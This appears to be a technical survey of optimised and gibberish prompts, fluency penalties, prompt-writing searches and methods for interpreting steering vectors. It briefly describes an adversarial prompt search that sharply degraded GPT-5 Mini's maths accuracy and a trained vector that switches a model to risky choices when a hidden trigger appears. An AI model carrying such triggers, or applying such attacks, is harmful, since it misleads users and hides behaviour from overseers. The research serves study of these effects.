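When the search started from arbitrary tokens, it did about as well as GPT-4, coming closer to the original on 54% of the prompts. When it started from one of GPT-4's suggestions, it came closer on 92%. For "Give 5 examples of common family values.", GPT-4 suggested "Can you share examples of widely accepted family values?", with a divergence of 9.0. The search turned this into "letzten bott Five examples ofecommon family valuesily", with a divergence of 2.2. As in the soil example, the garbled version includes the number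 of examples, which GPT-4 had left out.

Some strings matched their original prompts poorly. For the prompt "I started eating healthier.", the search reduced the divergence from 41.8 to 23.9, which is still higher than the divergence for most of GPT-4's suggestions for other prompts.

The study shows that this kind of search finds unreadable prompts more easily than readable ones, not that gibberish controls a model better than English does. In this experiment, the original prompt is always readable and has a divergence of 0, and the search hardly ever found anything as good. GPT-4 also produced its suggestions without testing them, while the search could test a great many strings.

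The rarity of fluent strings could by itself explain why searches end in unreadable ones. Ten fluent GPT-2 tokens take 37 bits to specify, against 156 for ten arbitrary tokens, so only about one string in $10^{36}$ is fluent. Unless a search rewards fluency or starts from fluent text, it has almost no chance of ending on a fluent string, even if fluent strings work just as well.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues put this in terms of probability. Searching for a question $q$ that leads to an answer $a$ usually means maximising $P(a \mid q)$, which ignores $P(q)$, the probability that anyone would write the question. In their tests on 371 questions, a search without $P(q)$ often found strings that made the answer more probable than the real question did. Such a search continues past the point where a normal question would have been good enough, because its objective only rewards making the answer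 more probable. Patel and colleagues likewise conclude that training has to reward readability explicitly, because neither vectors nor strings of tokens are inherently readable.

### Fewer odd tokens, but no better match

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways of making their strings more readable. One was a fluency penalty, which reduced the number of odd characters but made the strings imitate the original prompts less well. The search without the penalty came closer to the originals on 70% of the prompts. A stronger penalty made the strings more probable as text but further increased their divergence from the originals.

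They also removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary because they didn't occur in a collection of English text. This got rid of foreign words and special symbols with no significant effect on the divergence, so they were dispensable, even if they sometimes carried meaning, like "két" in the prompt about soil. But the strings were no easier to understand. The one for family values became "great values some proved For family Family importance".

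A single example like this one is weak evidence about the methods, because each search started from a GPT-4 suggestion chosen at random for that search. For the family values prompt, the ordinary search started at a divergence of 9.0 and the two restricted searches at nearly 17. Such differences should mostly average out over 100 prompts.

### Evil twins on other models

Melamed and colleagues tested the 100 strings on 14 models and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search, got the top rating for 71 strings. Gemini Pro got it for 75 and GPT-4 for 62, while Claude 3 Haiku had the fewest, 36. A string that looks like a quirk of one model can therefore work on models from other companies.

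These strings started as English written by GPT-4, and many still contained pieces of it, which may explain the result. One included "data model for a driver on a car", which is most of the original request. A capable model could work out the rest, as a person might. Consistent with this, Rakotonirina and colleagues mention an earlier finding that strings with more English words transferred best. The study gives no ratings for the original prompts or for GPT-4's suggestions, so it doesn't show how much the garbling reduced performance.

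The Pythia models differ only in size, and the searches on them started from arbitrary tokens, so leftover English can't explain their results. Strings from larger Pythia models transferred well to smaller ones, but strings from smaller models transferred less well to larger ones. On the model with 6.9 billion weights, its own strings had an average divergence of 19.7, compared with 22.5 for strings from a model with 410 million weights and 28.5 for strings from the smallest model, with 70 million. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on a small model and using the result on a large one. The Pythia results suggest that this works nearly as well as searching on the large model, as long as the small model isn't tiny.

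### Whether the model finds them unreadable too

Replacing the odd tokens in a string would change nothing if the model ignored them. Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a special token that stands for unknown text. The replacements generally changed the model's behaviour more for the searched strings than for the English originals. The researchers concluded that the searched strings depend on all their tokens, including those that look meaningless.

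But the special token is itself a strange input, and Rakotonirina and colleagues got more varied results when they made gentler changes to 208 of their ten-token strings. They could delete about 20% of the tokens without changing what the model, Pythia-6.9B, wrote next. They then tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each remaining one, and 76% of the tokens had at least one replacement that made no difference. Some had hundreds of such replacements, while others had only a few, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

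The last token could almost never be changed, and it usually leads into the continuation as ordinary text would. One string contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among fragments of code and ends with "they", after which the model writes "attack the body's own tissues." Much of that string is easy to explain once the continuation is known.

Some replacements had sensible effects. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of Arizona. But only about 3% of the replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation, and in those the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word only 59% of the time. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report a PEZ string for a question about motor racing that included "tyres gearbox Sebastian Václav Adams". The model answered "Václav Adams", apparently copying a name from the string,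 instead of the intended "Sebastian Vettel".

Token order also matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in their strings, it almost always ruined the continuation, and keeping the last token in place helped only slightly. They suspect that short groups of neighbouring tokens belong together, partly because the tokenizer splits words into pieces. So the strings are more than lists of keywords, although they have no grammar a person would recognise.

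The same tests on English gave similar results. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove 61% of the tokens from passages averaging 39 tokens without changing what the model wrote next. The remainder often looked like a telegram or a list. By this measure, gibberish is less unusual than it seems, because most of the grammar in normal text doesn't affect the model's output either. These results are for continuations of about eight tokens, and longer responses may well depend on more of the prompt.

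Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied the activations of 17 models with up to three billion weights. A simple classifier could tell searched strings from English prompts by the activations at the last token, even using only a few numbers from each. The same kind of classifier did little better than chance at telling English prompts from random ones, so the first classifier was apparently detecting something other than disorder.

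The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities. In models trained to follow instructions, the probabilities for a gibberish string and its English original started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. Some of that final agreement is guaranteed, because the researchers kept only strings that imitated the original reasonably well. The divergence in the middle is more informative because it suggests that the model reaches a similar output by a partly different route. But setting the most distinctive numbers in the activations to zero disrupted both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers, so there is no sign of a separate mechanism for gibberish.

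To test whether the strings look garbled only because tokens are often pieces of words, the same researchers trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words. For "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed", the search found a string that begins "Timothy telling None display colours page wipes Pete visor beamed" and ends with "show puzzle!" Every word is real, and several fit the subject, but the string isn't a sentence.

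The strings also used rarer words than the originals. The researchers suggest that rare tokens appear too seldom in training for models to handle them normally, which may give the search a stronger signal. A simpler explanation is that most words in any vocabulary are rare, so a search with no preference for common ones will mostly pick rare ones.

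## Requiring the prompt to be fluent

The objectives of AutoPrompt and PEZ don't favour ordinary English, so the prompts they find are rarely fluent. A fluency penalty adds a term to the objective that lowers a prompt's score for each token to which a language model assigns low probability. Melamed and colleagues got fewer odd tokens with such a penalty, but the resulting prompts were worse at imitating the originals. When the aim is to do a task rather than imitate a prompt, some experiments found that requiring fluency did not reduce performance, and others found that it removed a third or more of the gain from the learned prompt.

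### Noise, projection and a penalty

Shi and colleagues built their method, FluentPrompt, on the simple search that projects the prompt after every gradient step. They added random noise to each step:

$$e^{i} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(e^{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{E}(e^{i-1}) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta_i}\;z\right)$$

Here $e^{i}$ is the prompt after step $i$, $\mathcal{E}$ is the loss, $\eta$ sets the step size and $z$ is noise drawn from a normal distribution. The strength of the noise, $\beta_i$, falls from 1 to 0.0001 during training.

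Noise can restart a search that projection has stalled. In the earlier example with tokens at 0 and 1, projection kept undoing the step from 0 to 0.2. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so roughly one step in four carries $x$ past 0.5, and projection then picks the token at 1. In practice, the noise didn't consistently raise accuracy, but it made the prompts more varied, which was useful to Shi and colleagues because they wanted to study what good prompts have in common.

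The penalty is the second term of the loss:

$$\mathcal{E}(e) = -\lambda_{\text{task}}\log p(y \mid e, x) - \lambda_{\text{fluency}}\log p(e)$$

The two weights add up to 1. The first term is low when the prompt makes the right label $y$ probable for the input $x$. The $p(e)$ in the second term is the probability that the same frozen model, GPT-2 Large, assigns to the prompt.

Shi and colleagues tried fluency weights from 0.003 to 0.3 and got the best results with 0.003. Even that small a weight has a noticeable effect, because $\log p(e)$ adds up over the tokens. In a ten-token prompt with a perplexity of a million, each of the nine predicted tokens adds about 13.8 to the negative log-probability, for a total of 124. Multiplying by 0.003 gives a penalty of 0.37, compared with a task loss of 0.69 for guessing between two labels. At a weight of 0.3, the penalty would be about 37, and the task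 would hardly matter.

The Kubrick phrase, with its perplexity of 13.1, came from this search with five tokens. The garbled string that was about equally accurate came from a search without noise or penalty. The averages for ten-token prompts look rather different:

| Task | No prompt | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Perplexity without penalty | Perplexity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
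| SST-2 | 66.5% | 87.55% | 88.86% | 940,000 | 19,000 |
| Amazon | 75.8% | 75.31% | 86.37% | 1,700,000 | 34,000 |
| AGNews | 49.7% | 74.56% | 76.43% | 3,400,000 | 25,000 |

Shi and colleagues report perplexity as an average logarithm, which fell from 13.75 to 9.86 for SST-2. A logarithm of 9.86 is a perplexity of about 19,000, more than a third of the 50,257 for a model that gave every token equal probability. The typical "fluent" prompt was therefore still far from English. Perplexity varied widely between prompts, and the Kubrick phrase is one of the best cases.

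With the penalty at this level, accuracy rose on all three tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because it sets the best of five penalty weights against a single unpenalised setting. The best weight was also the smallest of the five, which suggests that heavier penalties reduced accuracy.

The examples also show that a prompt can have low perplexity without being readable. Among the prompts for news topics, the one with the lowest perplexity, 2.4, is "pmwiki.php/main/Superhero", a piece of a web address that GPT-2 can predict very easily. It got 65.0%, while "netflix/genre/netflix", with a perplexity of 281, got 71.1%.

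### What the Kubrick phrase does

When classifying reviews, a language model tends to give higher scores to label words that were common in its training text, regardless of the review. Suppose GPT-2's score for "positive" relative to "negative" is always 2 too high. A mildly negative review that should score −1 then scores +1 and is labeled positive. Any prompt text that lowers the score by 2 for every review corrects this, even if it contains no instruction.

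To measure this bias, Shi and colleagues gave the model a prompt followed by a text with no opinion in it, such as "This is a movie review", and computed the entropy of the label probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

With two labels, the entropy is 0.69 if the model gives each label 50% and 0.33 if it gives one label 90%. Among the prompts the search found, those with higher entropy tended to have higher accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.61 for film reviews, 0.75 for product reviews and 0.43 for news. This would explain why "disappointing." followed by two line breaks gets 84.4% on film reviews, since a negative word can offset a bias towards the label "positive".

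The good prompts for film reviews also tended to be about films. Shi and colleagues had GPT-3 continue the ten best of these prompts and ten random sentences, then counted words such as "movie" and "director". The counts averaged 23.4 for the prompts and 1.3 for the random sentences. A fairer test of whether the subject matters would have compared the good prompts with poor prompts that were also about films.

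In the most telling experiment, Shi and colleagues searched without labels for prompts that balance the label words over many unlabelled texts and also make those texts more probable. These prompts reached 88.2% accuracy on film reviews, 85.3% on product reviews and 68.0% on news. They kept 97%, 90% and 68%, respectively, of the gain from the penalised prompts trained with labels.

When GPT-2 classifies reviews, a prompt can produce nearly all of the improvement without any information about which reviews are positive. GPT-2 could already tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the prompt mostly corrects a bias in its answers. Reading the words *Kubrick, "The Shining* would not reveal this. Shi and colleagues found no prompts that state the task, which they suggest may be because GPT-2 Large was never trained to follow instructions.

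### A network that writes prompts

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a small network to write prompts one token at a time. A frozen language model, usually distilGPT-2, reads the prompt so far and produces a vector. A few trainable layers alter that vector, and the model's output layer turns it into a score for every possible next token. A second model then attempts the task with the finished prompt, and reinforcement learning adjusts the trainable layers according to the result. The method therefore needs no gradients from the second model.

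They also tested how much performance a prompt loses when it has to be fluent. GPT-2 XL had to rewrite negative restaurant reviews from Yelp as positive ones, or the reverse, without changing what they were about. Automatic classifiers scored each rewrite for content, style and grammar, and the researchers multiplied the three scores.

Without a prompt, the average score was 33.6. The unrestricted search raised it to 61.4 with prompts such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", whose average perplexity was 254,000. Deng and colleagues then restricted the search to the 20 most probable tokens under GPT-2 at each position. Perplexity fell to 82 and the score fell to about 47, so the fluent prompts kept just under half of the gain.

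One fluent prompt for making reviews positive was "I love my life (". Such prompts still produced the right mood, but the content score dropped from 72.1 to 52.4. A reader might have predicted the drop from the prompt, since it sets a tone but includes no instruction to preserve the review's content.

However, one readable, hand-written prompt worked as well as the gibberish, scoring 62.3. It presents the text and continues "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive". The fluent search could not have found this prompt because it was limited to five tokens. Two other hand-written prompts with much the same meaning scored only 50.5 and 47.4, so clear requests did not reliably work with GPT-2 XL.

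### Rewarding low perplexity

Patel and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to RLPrompt's reward instead of restricting the choice of tokens. On film reviews with DistilGPT-2, a five-token search for accuracy alone found "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which got 81%. With a perplexity weight of 0.01, the search found "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which got 71%. When only perplexity counted, it found "Site Style Set Style :", which got 50%, no better than guessing. Fifteen-token prompts got 78%, 69% and 50% under the same three settings. At both lengths, the prompts found with the 0.01 weight kept about 68% of the accuracy gain over guessing.

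The penalty brought in more common English words, but Patel and colleagues found the prompts largely unrelated to film reviews and, strangely, often about computers. The last word of each five-token prompt may be an exception. Deng and colleagues noticed that words such as "absolutely", "profoundly" and "downright" kept turning up in their prompts for reviews. When they put "Absolutely" alone between the review and the label word, RoBERTa-large got 91.7% right and GPT-2 Large 87.8%. The word fits there in English, because "absolutely" after a review leads naturally to "great" or "terrible". In the prompt that begins "Buffer Response Pattern Cache", those first four words may be mostly filler.

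On Yelp reviews, the same penalty reduced the content score by only about 10% at moderate weights. Individual words became easier to recognise, but the prompts still didn't make sense as a whole. At a weight of 1, the search optimised for low perplexity and made no progress on the task.

Patel and colleagues also compared soft prompts with PEZ, using a small T5 model and the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. The best soft prompt got 62% right. PEZ got 38%, the same as no prompt, so they didn't go on to test PEZ with a fluency penalty. The soft prompt may have done nothing except switch the model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes". Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, report that "yes" is the more common answer and that always giving it scores 62%, so always answering "no" would score 38%.

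Its nearest tokens fit this explanation. Across five soft prompts of 100 vectors, "yes" appears dozens of times among Romanian words such as "spalat" ("washed"). Unless the vectors started as copies of "yes", this may be a rare case in which nearest tokens reveal the behaviour. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about whether readable prompts can get a model to answer reading questions, because the soft prompt probably couldn't either.

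### Why the results disagree

Patel and colleagues call the trade-off between readability and performance fundamental, but Shi and colleagues gained accuracy from their penalty. Much of the difference probably comes from how far each search had to lower perplexity. Going from a million to 19,000 may only require dropping the strangest tokens, whereas Deng and colleagues went down to 82 and lost half of the gain.

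The strength of Patel and colleagues' weight of 0.01 is hard to judge because it depends on whether the reward used perplexity or its logarithm. At a perplexity of 10,000, the penalty would be 100 with perplexity itself and 0.09 with the logarithm. The perplexities they list for BoolQ look like logarithms. They list 6.1 for the 100-token mixture of Romanian and English, and a true perplexity that low would make the mixture easier to predict than the Kubrick phrase. If these are natural logarithms, 6.1 corresponds to a perplexity of about 450, and the 2.8 they list for natural text corresponds to about 17.

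The optimisers differ too. FluentPrompt uses a gradient that indicates how to change each vector, both for the task and for fluency. RLPrompt receives only a single reward after writing the whole prompt, and Deng and colleagues found that reward unstable even without a fluency goal. Adding a fluency penalty can therefore lower scores by making the search worse at finding good prompts, even if good fluent prompts exist.

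The two groups' setups also differed. Both used SST-2, but Shi and colleagues used a model with 774 million weights, while Patel and colleagues used one with 82 million and trained on few examples. On Amazon reviews, Shi and colleagues' search without a penalty did slightly worse on average than no prompt. A penalty that keeps such a search near ordinary text can easily help. RLPrompt already worked without a penalty, so adding one had more room to reduce its performance.

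### Leaving out unlikely tokens

In *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable*, Choi, Bae and colleagues (2024) trace RLPrompt's odd tokens to the way it scores them. Its network scores 50,272 tokens using a vector of only 768 numbers, so it can't get every score right. The errors are largest for tokens that it rarely tries, and the search wastes time on the ones it overrates.

The usual rule for turning scores into probabilities makes this worse. RLPrompt gives a token with score $Q$ a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, which is never zero. With $\alpha = 1$, if one good token has a score of 5 and 50,000 others have a score of 0, the good token's probability is only $148/50{,}148$, or 0.3%. RLPrompt reduces this problem by choosing only among the highest-scoring tokens, but these can include overrated ones.

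Choi and colleagues changed the term in the objective that encourages variety, from ordinary entropy to a version called sparse Tsallis entropy. The best policy then gives each token the probability

$$\pi(z) = \max\left(\frac{Q(z)}{\alpha} - \tau,\; 0\right),$$

where the threshold $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, $\tau$ is 4, the good token gets a probability of 1 and all the others get exactly 0. They also ignored every token outside the 10,000 that an ordinary language model finds most likely at that position.

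Across seven classification tasks with RoBERTa-large and 16 examples per label, their method averaged 82.8%, RLPrompt 81.6% and soft prompts 75.4%. Soft prompts are a weak baseline here because training them on so few examples is unreliable. On SST-2, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points across training sets. Even so, soft prompts were clearly more accurate on Yahoo topic classification, which has the most labels (ten), with 59.7% against 49.5%.

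Some of the resulting prompts are nearly English. "This language delivery feels consistently", followed by a blank, could come from a real film review. Others are ungrammatical, such as "Daniel is however already is", a prompt for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Choi and colleagues say the method doesn't guarantee grammatical sentences. They had GPT-4V, a model that can read images, rate the interpretability of prompts describing pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. Prompts from their method averaged between 2.3 and 3.6 on three sets of ten pictures, compared with 1.7 to 2.1 for PEZ, but no people rated them.

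The size of the filter helps explain why this restriction did not hurt performance while Deng and colleagues' hurt it so much. Allowing 10,000 tokens excludes only the least likely ones and leaves plenty of room for a useful string, whereas allowing only 20 forces the prompt to be fluent. Performance also fell when Choi and colleagues narrowed their own filter too far.

### Asking people whether the penalty helps

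*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tests whether penalised strings are easier for people to interpret. It addresses a different problem, finding a short text that strongly activates one feature of a sparse autoencoder. One feature of Gemma 2 2B, for example, responds to text about the Marvel films. Readability matters because the text is meant to show people what the feature responds to.

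Adding a fluency penalty to a token-swapping search weakened the activation, and heavier penalties weakened it more. Three raters, one of them an author, judged strings for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches known examples). They agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65). Strings found with and without the penalty got similar ratings, with no significant difference.

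How strongly a string activated the feature did matter. In the search without a penalty, activation and rating were correlated at 0.645, and most strings that beat the strongest known example were easy to interpret even though they weren't optimized for fluency. For example, a string full of words about magnets shows what a magnet feature responds to even if it is ungrammatical.

Cardoso and colleagues' own method, also called ADAPT, got significantly higher ratings. It first builds strings from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then swaps tokens and applies a fluency penalty mainly towards the end. It also achieved stronger activation, so the experiment can't show whether starting from likely text made the strings easier to interpret.

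The raters had an explanation and examples of each feature, so they were judging whether a known pattern was visible. Fluency might help more with the harder task of working out an unknown pattern. The result also may not carry over to classification prompts, because a string that activates a feature usually has to contain what the feature detects, while the Kubrick phrase can work without mentioning the task.

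### Prompts proposed by a language model

If a language model writes the candidates, they are fluent from the start and the search needs no penalty. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a search of this kind:

1. Pick a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only a simple starting prompt.
2. Run it on a few training examples and record the model's reasoning, its answers and any feedback, such as an error message.
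3. Show this record to a language model and ask it for a better prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, add it to the pool and score it on a validation set.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average score.

The first step chooses among the prompts that score highest on at least one validation example, and favours those that do so on many. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the step always picked the best prompt so far.

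The resulting prompts are real instructions. One task was to write a second search query for a question that a single document can't answer. The starting prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The final prompt is about a page long, with instructions to search for what the first document left out. For instance, if that document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A person could learn something from this prompt, but not from "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

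Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to raise Qwen3 8B's average score across six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning reached 48.9, even though it used 24,000 trial runs per task and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. The prompts also transferred well between models. Prompts found with Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts found with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

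Fluent instructions can still have effects that a reader would not predict. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the goal of the prompt search, looking for prompts that make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt specifies an answer format and mentions that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and most responses ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer.

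### Comparing proposed prompts with soft prompts

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning and with other methods that write prompts, but not with soft prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that soft prompts usually recover at least 90% of what reinforcement learning adds. Even if GEPA beats reinforcement learning, we can't infer from this that it would beat soft prompts, because the two studies used different tasks and reinforcement learning added much more in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. On the GEPA task where reinforcement learning helped most, a set of 30 competition problems, it beat GEPA by 38% to 32%, a difference of about two problems.

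Deng and colleagues made an older direct comparison. One of their baselines edits a hand-written instruction phrase by phrase and keeps the edits that help. On seven tasks with RoBERTa-large, this baseline averaged 69.4% and soft prompts averaged 69.2%. On four further tasks, most with many labels, the baseline averaged 32.2% and soft prompts averaged 66.6%. RoBERTa-large was never trained to follow instructions, so a current model would probably make better use of an edited instruction.

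A controlled test would adapt the same model with each method and keep the rest of the input the same. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) sets up GEPA, soft prompts and prefixes this way, with GEPA rewriting only the instruction. The methods still use different information, since GEPA uses scores and text, while gradients indicate how to change every number in a soft prompt.

The best recent evidence concerns real tokens rather than vectors. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the first tokens of a model's response to a mathematics problem. GEPA produced explicit instructions to reason, 9 tokens long for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and 64 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The other method, which searched for short token cues, did better on three benchmarks, even though only GEPA used correct answers. However, the comparison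 included only one GEPA run per model, and neither model had been trained to follow instructions, which puts a method that writes instructions at a disadvantage.

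## Reading steering vectors through tokens and features

A search for hard prompts always produces text, even if the text is odd, but a steering vector comes with no text except perhaps the examples used to build it. Because the vector is added to activations partway through the model, it has no natural nearest token, and anyone who wants to read it must first choose what to compare it with.

Looking up the closest embeddings at least makes sense as a calculation for a soft prompt. It makes less sense for a steering vector built from middle-layer activations. By a middle layer, the activation at the word "bland" no longer resembles the embedding of "bland", because it also contains information about the desserts and about what might come next. Subtracting one activation from another, as in "Love" minus "Hate", also removes what they have in common, so the result may not resemble the activation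 of any text.

### The logit lens

The model also has a vocabulary at its output. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 22 is still part of the final activation, from which the model computes its token scores. The logit lens applies this last step to the steering vector itself, as if the layers in between did nothing. If $u_t$ is the output vector for token $t$, the token's score is

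$$s_t = u_t^\top v,$$

and the reading consists of the highest-scoring tokens.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the lens on vectors produced by fine-tuning. Out-of-context reasoning is when a model learns something that no single training example states. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the safe option in many invented scenarios without ever labelling it as safe, and the model could then report that it was cautious. In another, the model learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and could then identify the city as Tokyo.

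They trained a single layer with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Then they looked at what LoRA added to the activations at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along one line, so the training had in effect produced a steering vector.

For the model trained on safe choices, the top ten tokens at layer 22 included "lowering", "cautious", "reductions" and "cautions", along with words for reducing in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, though the tenth was "clarinet". For Tokyo, the list included "teger", "URI" and "engender", and nothing on it suggested Japan. The vectors for the other tasks weren't readable either.

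Even the good list is a bit misleading. Eight of its ten tokens seem relevant, but six are about reduction and only two about caution. Someone who didn't know what the vector was for might guess that it makes the model write smaller numbers. Wang and colleagues already knew its purpose when they judged which tokens were related to risk or safety.

The scores don't show which list to trust. The top token scored 0.08 for safety and 0.07 for Tokyo. If these are cosine similarities, the top token for a random direction would typically score about 0.07 too. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the safety list, because its tokens share a meaning.

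The layer at which a vector is added may explain part of the difference between tasks, because the lens leaves out more computation when a vector enters earlier. The safety vector worked best at layer 22, the Tokyo vector at layer 15, and a vector for an unnamed mathematical function at layer 2. But the tasks also differ, since a preference for caution can favour certain words directly, whereas "Tokyo" is right only when someone asks for the city's name.

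A list of tokens also can't express a condition. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the input and safe ones otherwise. They added the same vector every time, yet the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They tentatively explain that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger if there is one. A reader could not learn that a trigger exists from any tokens the lens gave for this vector.

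### Splitting a vector into features

The features of a sparse autoencoder provide something other than tokens to compare a vector with. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, converts an activation $a$ into a list $f$ of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

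The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. There are many more features than numbers in an activation, but training encourages only a few to be above zero at once. Each feature has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and a person or a language model names it by reading the texts where it is strongest.

A steering vector has as many numbers as an activation, so a sparse autoencoder can encode it. Ideally, the result would be a short list of named features that add up to the vector. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that this list can be almost entirely wrong. They encoded a vector that made Gemma 2 2B more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction. The strongest feature was number 4888, with a strength of 95.0. When they encoded a vector of zeros, feature 4888 still had a strength of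 89.1, and four of the top five features were the same for both vectors.

Those features come from the encoder's bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$. Activations from ordinary text always have a large negative component in the direction of feature 4888, and the bias offsets it so that the feature normally ends up near zero. Building a steering vector by subtraction cancels the constant negative component, but the encoder still adds its bias. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because it doesn't restore that component.

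The other problem is that feature strengths can't be negative, while a steering vector often works by reducing something. Of the features that were active on either kind of example used to build the corrigibility vector, 51.2% were stronger on the negative examples. The encoder can only give these a strength of zero, and it may activate other features in their place. Suppose feature A points along $(1, 0)$, feature B points along $(-0.82, 0.57)$, and the steering vector is $(-1, 0)$, which means "less A". Feature A gets zero, but the dot product with B is 0.82, so the reading is "more B", even if B has nothing to do with the behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found a pair of features at this angle. One was active on the negative examples, and the other, which was hardly active on any of the examples, showed up in the reading.

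One suggestion is to decompose the activations for the positive and negative examples into features separately, then subtract one list of features from the other. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. However, the result includes the autoencoder's errors from both decompositions.

### Features learned from differences

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, solve the mismatch differently, by training a new autoencoder on differences between activations. One of their vectors came from subtracting the average activation for general instructions from the average for biomedical questions and answers (PubMedQA). To split it up, they

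1. matched each token's activation in the biomedical text with the most similar activation in the general text and subtracted the second from the first, which gave a large set of small steering vectors;
2. trained an autoencoder with only 16 features on this set, with no bias in the decoder, so that every rebuilt vector is a sum of feature directions;
3. steered the model with each direction separately and had GPT-5.4 describe how the responses changed;
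4. checked each description against responses to new instructions and kept the directions that were relevant, distinct and well described.

The names therefore describe what adding a direction does, rather than which texts activate it. An autoencoder still can't give a direction a negative strength, but one trained on differences can learn "less A" as a separate direction.

In Qwen2.5-7B, four directions remained at layer 20. They made the model write about cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. In Llama-3.1-8B, one direction mostly made the model use the word "patients". To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that steering introduced into each of 128 responses. They then compared the names by the cosine similarity of their text embeddings. The average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the whole biomedical vector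 and 0.33 to 0.46 for its parts. Some of this improvement came from the filtering in the last step, which also made randomly chosen differences more consistent.

Singular value decomposition, a simpler method from linear algebra, gave more consistent directions than the autoencoder in three of four biomedical tests. But its directions had different labels, such as climate change and neural networks. Two reasonable methods can therefore split the same data into different parts, each with a plausible label. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition isn't unique, since it depends on the training sample, the random starting values and the number of features, although the concepts were broadly similar from run to run. They also used language models both to write and to grade the descriptions, and had no human judgements for comparison.

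At most four of the 16 biomedical directions survived in each test. Some of the others were duplicates, but the named parts still don't add up to the original vector. Someone who reads only these names would miss whatever the discarded directions do.

### Many vectors with one effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector's effect can never single out one direction as its meaning. For small changes, the model's output scores $o$ respond to a steering vector $v$ of strength $\alpha$ approximately linearly:

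$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $h$ is the activation and the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each score changes with each number in the activation. If there is a direction $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

so adding any amount of $v_0$ leaves the output unchanged. Infinitely many vectors then have the same effect, and no test of the model's behaviour can tell which is the "real" one.

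The added part can change the reading of a steering vector. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the output vectors for "tasty" and "Tuesday" are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Suppose also that a later layer always cancels changes to the second number. The steering vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ then both make the model write "tasty". The logit lens skips the later layer, so it gives "tasty" for the first vector and "Tuesday" for the second.

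The argument assumes that the model is smooth enough for the linear approximation and that directions like $v_0$ exist. The second assumption isn't obvious, because the model scores far more tokens than an activation has numbers, so every direction could in principle change the scores. $J$ also changes with the input, and $v_0$ must have no effect for any input. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that activations from 200 prompts vary noticeably in only about 60 of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions. But a direction in which activations normally vary little could still affect the output, and they concede that they haven't verified otherwise. If they used one activation per prompt, the 200 activations couldn't vary in more than 199 dimensions anyway.

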